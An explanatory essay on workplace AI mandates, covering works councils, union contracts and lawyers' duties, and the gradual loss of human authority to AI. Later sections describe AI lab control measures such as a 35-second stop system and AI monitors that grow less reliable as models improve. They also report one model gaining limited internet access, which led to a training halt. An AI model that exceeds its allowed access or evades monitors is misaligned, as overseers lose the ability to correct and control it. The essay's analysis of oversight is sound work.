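Employees have no general legal right to refuse to use AI, so their influence over an AI mandate comes mostly from works councils, union contracts and professional rules. A French works council can delay a rollout, and a German one can sometimes block it until the employer and the council agree on terms. A union contract can forbid the employer from requiring staff to use AI. Professional rules may require an individual employee to refuse an instruction.

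### Works councils in France and Germany

Employees elect a works council to represent them to management, whether or not they belong to a union. In France, an employer must consult the council before introducing new technology that is likely to affect staff. The council gives an opinion, but the employer may go ahead even if the council objects. German works councils have a stronger right, called co-determination, on some subjects. The employer can't act on those subjects until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides the matter.

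The first French ruling on workplace AI concerned a company that wanted to test several AI applications. Its works council repeatedly asked to be consulted and went to court when it wasn't, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), an employment-law journal. Management then opened a consultation, but in February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, held that even a pilot phase required prior consultation. The court suspended the project and fined the company, Mondaq reports.

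A year earlier, the Hamburg labour court had refused a works council's request to prohibit a medical-technology manufacturer's policy on ChatGPT (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The company let employees use ChatGPT at work if they wished, through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. German employers need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor staff, but the court saw no such risk where employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only in a browser, according to Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*. Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) explains that the guidelines didn't need the council's agreement either, because the company provided no AI of its own and nobody had to use ChatGPT.

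The two courts reached different decisions partly because they applied different laws. The French court asked whether the company had introduced new technology without consulting its staff, while the German court asked whether the employer had gained a way to monitor staff or had set binding rules of conduct. The facts also differed. The French company was rolling out its own applications, whereas the Hamburg employer supplied none, had no access to employees' private ChatGPT accounts, and did not require them to use ChatGPT.

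A typical AI mandate has none of the features that helped the Hamburg employer win. A company that requires 200 queries a month has to provide the accounts and count the queries, and counting them is monitoring. Even the employers' association Südwesttextil advises, in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), that any AI system that could theoretically monitor performance or behaviour needs the works council's agreement. This can include ordinary office tools. The law firm CMS points out in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that when Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting, it records who said what.

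Several more French rulings followed the one in Nanterre:

| Court and date | What the employer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Piloted several AI applications | Project suspended |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Introduced generative AI at two magazine publishers | Use suspended until consultation ends |
| Paris, September 2025 | Updated an HR chatbot without adding functions likely to affect staff | No consultation needed for the update |
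| Nanterre, January 2026 | Replaced its skills software with two tools for all staff | Consultation required |
| Paris, February 2026 | Ran a voluntary four-month trial of Copilot | No consultation needed |

The publishers in the Créteil case own trade titles such as *L'Usine Nouvelle*, according to a statement from the journalists' unions, SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the judge thought it clear that AI could affect journalists' working conditions.

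The January 2026 ruling is the most useful for judging a mandate. The employer argued that its old software already contained AI and that staff could choose whether to use the new tools. The court accepted that the new tools weren't substantially more capable, but still required consultation because they would reach every employee instead of two business units and their data would feed into annual reviews. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that the court looked at the effects on staff more than at the technology. By that reasoning, an employer that starts using an old Copilot log to rate staff may need to consult about it, even without installing new software.

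In the February 2026 case, the works council argued that Copilot might intensify work and eliminate jobs. The judge found these risks hypothetical and said that higher productivity isn't in itself a danger to health, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. Another council might do better with evidence like the eight-month study of an American technology firm, where AI did intensify work. The judge also relied on the trial being short and its users being volunteers, so an employer that makes a trial compulsory loses part of that defence.

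In Germany, a works council's rights depend on the form the mandate takes. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists co-determination rights over clear rules on how staff use AI tools, technology that can monitor staff, and AI-based principles for assessing them. A usage quota would probably fall under the first two, and an AI-generated performance rating under the third. If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can seek an injunction. A court may also decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the AI system, which is the closest these rules come to giving individuals a right to refuse.

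Works councils have much less power over whether AI replaces jobs. When AI leads to a major reorganisation, a German council can force the employer to agree a social plan, which typically compensates staff who lose out. It can also insist on negotiations about the reorganisation itself but can't force an agreement.

### What union contracts can forbid

A union can bargain for protections that the law doesn't provide. The Writers Guild of America did this in its contract with the Hollywood studios, which ended a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Article 72 of WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023) prohibits companies from requiring writers to use a generative AI program to write scripts or other literary material, but allows them to require other AI tools, such as one that detects plagiarism. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent, so either side can keep it out of the writing.

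The contract lets a studio generate a screenplay with ChatGPT and tell a writer to rewrite it, but removes much of the financial reason to do so. The studio must disclose where the text came from and pay the writer at least the minimum for a full screenplay, not the lower fee for a rewrite. It can't treat the AI-generated text as source material when deciding who gets the writing credit. Writers may still end up repairing AI drafts, which many would find as unwelcome as prompting the AI themselves.

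WGA members ratified a new contract in April 2026 with 90% in favour, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 terms on AI. It also requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The WGA's summary mentions no right to veto such a licence. The AI terms also don't guarantee that studios will hire as many writers as before.

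Politico's contract with its journalists' union, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

The union filed grievances against Politico in August 2024 over two AI products. One published unedited live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, gave subscribers 500-word reports that cited journalists' work, also without editorial review. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had not given proper notice of either product, bargained over them or provided human oversight. The union's account of the decision, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration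 on AI protections* (2025), says both products made factual errors that fell short of newsroom standards.

The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as used in these products, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That judgement concerned tools from 2024, and better models may weaken it. They wouldn't affect the finding on notice, because Politico owed the union 60 days' notice regardless of the quality of the output.

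After months of negotiation over the remedy, Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union got everything it wanted, but it took more than 15 months from its complaint. French courts can act much faster. In the January 2026 case, the works council sued on November 21 and got a ruling within ten weeks, and the company paused its rollout in the meantime (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026).

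Politico's breach was also unusually easy to prove, because no editor had reviewed anything. If an editor had spent 30 seconds glancing at each summary, the arbitrator would have had to decide how much oversight the contract required. A union that wants an oversight clause to work should specify who reviews the output, what they must read and how many items they can be given in a shift. Politico's clause doesn't let journalists refuse to use AI once the company has given notice and bargained.

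### What a lawyer can't leave to AI

Some employees answer to a professional body as well as to an employer. The American Bar Association, which writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, applied those rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and can't do, and to check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts against the originals and found them accurate may not need to read all the remaining contracts. But lawyers can't rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement, however accurate the system is. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

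A usage quota needn't conflict with these duties. An associate could send 200 queries a month asking for counter-arguments and check any that she uses. Confidentiality might still conflict with a quota, because the opinion requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. If the client refuses, the lawyer can't enter that information to meet the firm's quota.

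Output targets and deadlines are more dangerous because they can leave staff too little time to check the AI's work. Amendments to California's rules, quoted by Backer (2026), state that lawyers must verify that every authority exists and is accurate before submitting it to a court, including any that AI supplied. If an AI system drafts a brief citing 30 authorities and an associate needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes five hours. If a partner wants the brief filed in two hours, the associate can check only 12.

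The associate can't blame the partner, because lawyers remain bound by the rules even when they act on someone else's instructions, according to Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer*. If an ethical question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers are equally responsible for following it, according to the comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch. A partner who orders misconduct is also personally responsible, according to Washington State Bar News' *Do You Have a Minute?* (2026). The associate therefore has to refuse to file the brief until someone has checked the other 18 authorities.

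Many conflicts are less clear. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about how many contract summaries to check, and an associate who follows a partner's reasonable decision on an arguable question doesn't break the rules. So the partner who wants the work done quickly may also decide how much checking is enough.

A duty to refuse doesn't guarantee that the associate keeps the job. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), New York's highest court let a lawyer sue his former firm, which he said had fired him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct. In *Jacobson v. Knepper & Moga* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to allow a similar claim.

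Professional firms are adopting AI mandates all the same. The accounting firm KPMG tracks how staff use AI and planned to assess them against its AI objectives in their 2026 reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025). The American law firm Ropes & Gray has an approach that fits the duty of competence better, encouraging first-year lawyers to spend about 400 of their 1,900 billable hours on AI training and experiments, according to Legal Cheek's *Ropes Gray encourages juniors to spend 20% of billable hours on AI* (2025). The firm will usually have to cover the cost, because under Opinion 512 lawyers shouldn't charge clients for learning to use a tool they'll use in their practice generally.

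The duty of competence may eventually favour the employer. The opinion acknowledges that lawyers might one day have to use AI to do certain tasks competently. A lawyer who refused on principle to use it for those tasks would then breach the duty.

### Whether consultation helps or delays

Supporters of consultation argue that staff use AI more, and better, when they have helped to set the terms. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Kommentierte Muster-BV KI*, a model agreement for German workplaces, makes this case. An agreement can draw on what staff know about the work and make an employer's promises credible. Amazon's assurance about token counts didn't convince everyone, but if a German employer signed an agreement not to use the usage log in reviews, its works council could enforce it. Staff could then use AI, or decline to, without worrying about how it looked to their employer.

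Employers reply that consultation takes time. In France, it may delay a rollout by one month, or two if the works council calls in an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. Covington warns of substantial delays in Germany when a dispute goes to a conciliation committee. The German government wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting works councils' rights. It expects employers' associations and unions to propose changes to the law.

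A delay for consultation is easier to justify when the tool will be used for longer. Suppose that half the staff would use a tool without consultation, that each user gains the same amount, and that the employer will replace the tool after three years. A two-month delay leaves 34 months of use instead of 36. Consultation makes up for this if it raises the share of users from 50% to 53%. If the employer will replace the tool after one year, the share must rise to 60%. AI tools change quickly, so employers' concern about delay is reasonable. They could reduce the delay by agreeing general rules once, on monitoring and reviews for instance, instead of negotiating over each new model. The calculation leaves out any harm that consultation prevents, such as the harm from a bad system for rating staff.

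Nobody seems to have measured how much consultation raises the use of AI. The best survey, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), covers 440 German workplaces in 2025. Managers and works councils both reported that staff accepted AI more than in 2024. But every workplace in the survey had a works council, so it can't show what difference a council makes. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that acceptance grew because employees had used AI more themselves.

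The survey shows that legal rights don't guarantee cooperation. Management regularly involved the works council in introducing technology in some workplaces, but in others it didn't, and the two sides fought over the length of pilots, outside experts, performance monitoring and data. The number of workplaces with a specific agreement on AI rose from four to 31 in a year, but these are still a small minority. Works councils were also more likely than managers to expect that AI would leave employees less room to make decisions. If they are right, there is reason to negotiate over who makes decisions as well as over monitoring and jobs.

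### An employee with none of these protections

An engineer at a non-union American company who refuses to use AI at all is in a weak position, as the dismissals at Coinbase showed. US labour law protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act jointly over their working conditions, even without a union. If five engineers object to a token quota in a joint letter, their employer can't punish them for the letter, but it doesn't have to drop the quota. An engineer who complains to a manager alone may lack this protection.

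An employee's legal protection also depends on what they refuse to do. Most American states let people sue if an employer dismisses them for refusing to break the law. A manager in California who won't sign a false statement that a human corroborated a dismissal therefore has a much stronger case than one who won't open the software. The case of a claims officer who uses the AI system but won't sign claim denials that nobody has read falls between the two. The officer is complying with the mandate, and the insurer would find it awkward to explain in court why it punished someone for wanting to read the file. But the insurer may still be free to dismiss the officer unless a law requires someone to read it.

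Many employees will avoid confrontation by sending the tool filler prompts, which makes a useless tool look popular. Anyone who can risk it would do better to ask the manager in writing which decisions the mandate covers and how many files an officer should read before signing. A clear answer gives the officer an instruction to point to if something goes wrong. If no answer comes, the officer still has a dated record of having raised the problem.

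## Watching for a gradual loss of human authority

A written answer about which decisions belong to people can go out of date. Over the next few years, an organisation can hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a good reason, until its staff could no longer take them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to humanity as a whole, without any AI system seeking power. According to the paper, economies and states serve people fairly well because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI does those things instead, they could drift away from what people want. The paper says this could even end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

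The stakes are smaller in a single organisation, but the mechanism is similar and easier to observe. An insurer's claims officer can refuse to sign an outrageous denial, just as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. That possibility restrains the insurer even if it isn't written into any rule, but only for as long as the insurer needs claims officers.

Applied to organisations, the argument has four premises:

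1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more decisions.
2. Organisations that delegate those decisions gain on rivals that don't.
3. Each act of delegation is reasonable on its own.
4. The steps are hard to reverse together.

### How well the premises hold up

**AI becomes better or cheaper at more decisions.** People may again move on to more complex work, as they did when machines took over weaving and arithmetic. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines did narrow jobs, while AI may also outperform people at the work they would move to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, delegation would probably level off too.

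A stronger objection is that some tasks will keep needing people and will hold back the rest. The blogger onepercentrule, in *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, cites Stanford research in which such "weak links" make the acceleration from AI remarkably slow. This fits the finding that AI agents raised coding activity far more than software releases. But weak links may not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues include a model in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before AI can do everything. Inside a company, managers most want to shorten the human step that holds everyone up, as the decline of code review under the doubling target suggests.

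**Organisations that delegate gain on rivals.** Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they can't compete. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay of personal views by Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes a hypothetical business whose AI does almost everything better than rivals that still involve people. If people only slow the business down, its owners would have a powerful reason to give up control.

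But delegating too early can lose money. In the model by Athey and colleagues, an AI that finds the best option only half the time can leave a firm worse off than no AI at all. Laws can also hold every rival to the same standard. Kulveit and colleagues counter that limiting AI sacrifices some of its value, and that the more value is lost, the harder companies will try to get around the limits. For example, a manager might satisfy California's corroboration rule by rereading the software's own data, so the company could keep a human step and still gain most of the speed. Countries that limit AI may also lose ground to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps. Even so, a stopgap is worth having if it gives people time to find something better.

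**Each step is reasonable on its own.** One objection is that the steps might therefore be reasonable together, and that if they weren't, the company's board, auditors or, in some companies, works council would surely notice. Kulveit and colleagues consider the equivalent objection for society, that states, markets and culture keep one another in check. They answer that these systems can also influence one another in harmful ways, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape laws and attitudes. The same incentives to use AI also act on all of them at once.

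This answer applies well to a company's internal auditors. If they also have to meet an AI usage quota, they may check the claims system with a similar model that misses the same errors. The answer applies less well to a body with its own legal powers, such as a German works council. A series of steps can also leave claimants worse off even if each one is reasonable for the insurer.

**The steps are hard to reverse together, because people may lose the skills to do the work without AI.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, often before it can. A company can usually cancel a software contract, and Duolingo and Amazon both reversed policies on AI use fairly quickly. But those policies concerned how the companies measured AI use, and their staff still knew how to do the work.

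Suppose an insurer has ten claims officers, each of whom can train one recruit at a time in three months (the numbers are invented). If AI replaces five officers, the insurer can rebuild the team in three months. With four left, it needs six months, because they can train only four recruits in the first round. With one left, it needs a year. Replacing the sixth officer saves as much salary as replacing the fifth but doubles the recovery time. With nobody left, the insurer would have to find trainers elsewhere, and there may be none if its rivals made the same choice.

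This premise is the best supported for a single organisation because it depends on staffing and training, which managers control and can measure, and not on a forecast about AI.

### AI developers as the test case

Companies that build AI probably delegate more of their own work to it than anyone else does. They also compete fiercely, so if the argument is right, a loss of human authority should show up there early.

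In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, conducted 53 in-depth interviews and analysed records of how staff used Claude Code. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. That was the lowest band, so the result doesn't distinguish people who could delegate nothing from those who could delegate a fifth. The respondents were also judging their own company's product.

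Shibu (2025) reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that staff worried about losing skills, working less with colleagues and losing their jobs. A Deseret News column (2025) compares some senior engineers' fears about their basic skills with the experience of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and then did worse without it than they had before using it. The engineers' fears are only self-reported, but the doctors' decline suggests they have some basis.

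According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase by September 2026, and each new Claude model directly speeds up the development of the next. The 90% can't be compared with the survey's 20%, because the survey measured what staff could hand over completely, while the filing measures how much of the code Claude wrote. An engineer could have Claude write every line and still reject half of it. To tell whether authority has moved, outsiders would need to know what share of those contributions an engineer examined before merging them.

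OpenAI has published more about who can approve and stop its models' work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may take part in these reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. People therefore have formal authority over each stage, but those who approve a release lead a company that benefits from it.

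Because nobody could approve every action that a model takes within a stage, each research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the job is safe. A system called Control Room gives the job an identity number and checks that it still has permission whenever it needs output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused until it recovers. The stop mechanism is separate from the researchers' code, which changes often, so it doesn't depend on each team building its own.

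When OpenAI trains advanced models, another AI model monitors the training and can order a stop, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Letting AI stop work is much safer than letting it approve work, because a mistaken stop usually only causes a delay. But people may then rely on the monitor to notice trouble, and it can miss things. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar problem in government, where people may be able to review AI's decisions only by using more AI.

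The 35 seconds also start only after a person or the monitor has decided to stop the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes rules from August under which OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to show it was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A halt under these rules could take an hour, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem and deciding whether to stop. The rule is still a good one, because staff are expected to pause the activity when they are unsure.

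These companies' behaviour gives the argument mixed support. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched, a cost that a less careful rival could avoid. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly doubt that they can safely slow down alone. Yet competition hasn't made it impossible to halt work for at least days or weeks at a time. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days after one of them got limited internet access in September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks.

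### The dispute of November 2026

A public dispute broke out on November 25 over whether people should hand decisions to highly capable AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The claim about their views comes from unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

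Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society has had time to adapt. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and argued that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if AI governed more efficiently. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes the statement at length and finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public comments. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei's statement and the Axios report could both be accurate,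 because some of the staff may disagree with their chief executive.

Amodei distinguished governing society from completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating tasks could save many lives, but he may want limits where it would eliminate too many jobs too quickly or let AI build its successors without meaningful human supervision. He didn't say where those limits should be.

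Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month and said that people must stay in control. Neither named Anthropic in the remarks that Mills (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mills reports that Amodei in turn accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

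All three say they oppose letting AI govern, and all three run businesses that automate more and more work. They haven't settled whether enough automated tasks can amount to governing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can happen without anyone choosing it. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car and a parliament but much less so for an insurer, because refusing a claim is both a routine task and an exercise of power over the claimant.

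Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safety methods improve. InfoCom reports that shared standards would keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage, but that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. The suggested basis is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories. Zvi doubts that any company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and knows of no good alternative except not building it.

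### Four indicators an organisation can track

An employer can find out whether its own people are losing control, even though it can't settle that dispute. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised, but they set no thresholds. The four indicators below are closer to daily work, and an employer should record them separately for each entry on its list of decisions.

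One measure is **the share of decisions that no person examined**. A decision should count as examined if someone opened the evidence, which software can usually log. A high share matters for decisions listed as a person's to make, because it measures the gap between formal and real authority. It is no cause for alarm where managers deliberately let AI act alone.

**Time per review.** The share of reviews shorter than the time needed to read the file is a better measure than the average review time, which can hide unread files. If the officer who reads ten files in a hundred spends 40 minutes on each of those and ten seconds on each of the rest, the average is just over four minutes, which might look acceptable for routine claims. Faster reviews aren't always worse, since a clearer screen can save time, so the employer should compare review times with the share of planted errors that reviewers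 catch.

To check whether staff can still do the work unaided, the employer could have each officer decide a few ordinary files without AI every few months, and have a colleague mark them without knowing whose they are. The employer should look at results for the whole team, because a few files are weak evidence about one person. It should also count how many staff can do the work at all, since recent recruits may never have learned it. The Deseret News column asks whether lost skills matter if AI brings better results. Losing a skill may not matter if nobody will need it again, but reviewers need to know how to do the work to spot the AI's mistakes, and the organisation needs people who can do it whenever it switches the system off.

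**The cost of switching the system off.** The licence fee is the least of it. Let V be the number of cases that arrive each day, h the number of staff who can decide them unaided, and k the number each can properly decide in a day. If the staff can't keep up, the backlog after T working days without the system is

(V − hk)T

Suppose 100 claims arrive each day and each officer can decide ten. If the system stopped for 11 working days, 770 claims would be left waiting with three officers remaining, or 440 with six. An employer can check this estimate by switching the system off for one planned day, which will also show whether staff still know where to find the policy documents.

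### The trend that should trigger a halt

The warning sign is that a growing share of the system's decisions goes unexamined while staff become less able to take over those decisions themselves. Either change alone may have an innocent explanation. Together they mean that the organisation is depending more on the system while losing the means to correct or replace it.

If the unexamined share rises without anyone having approved it, the employer should first call a freeze, delegating nothing more and not raising output targets. Three monthly rises in a row would be a workable signal. Random fluctuation alone would put any given four readings in ascending order about one time in 24, so there would be occasional false alarms, but a freeze does little harm.

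If reviews are also getting too short for staff to read the file, or staff are getting worse results when they work without AI, the employer should halt the delegation and return those decisions to the previous degree of delegation, for example from "AI acts unless vetoed" to "AI recommends". Staff will then decide more slowly for a while, so the employer will also have to lower their targets.

The organisation has to stop replacing people while it still has enough of them to cope without the system. Suppose the insurer decides it could tolerate 500 waiting claims after 11 working days. It then needs at least six officers, since five would leave 550, and managers should stop replacing officers before they reach that minimum. The backlog could exceed the limit even if nobody leaves. If the six officers lose practice and manage only eight files a day each, it would be 572. Unless the system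 is doing more harm than the delay would, an insurer that already has too few officers shouldn't simply switch it off, because claimants would suffer from the delay. It should hire and train people first, and hand over nothing more to the system until they are ready.

Managers can usually find a reason to discount this month's figures. As a remedy, based on OpenAI's rule for security alerts, the halt should take effect a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, after the figures cross the threshold, unless someone shows that the alarm is false. The person who judges that evidence should have no bonus that depends on the system's output, and claims officers should be able to send them evidence too.
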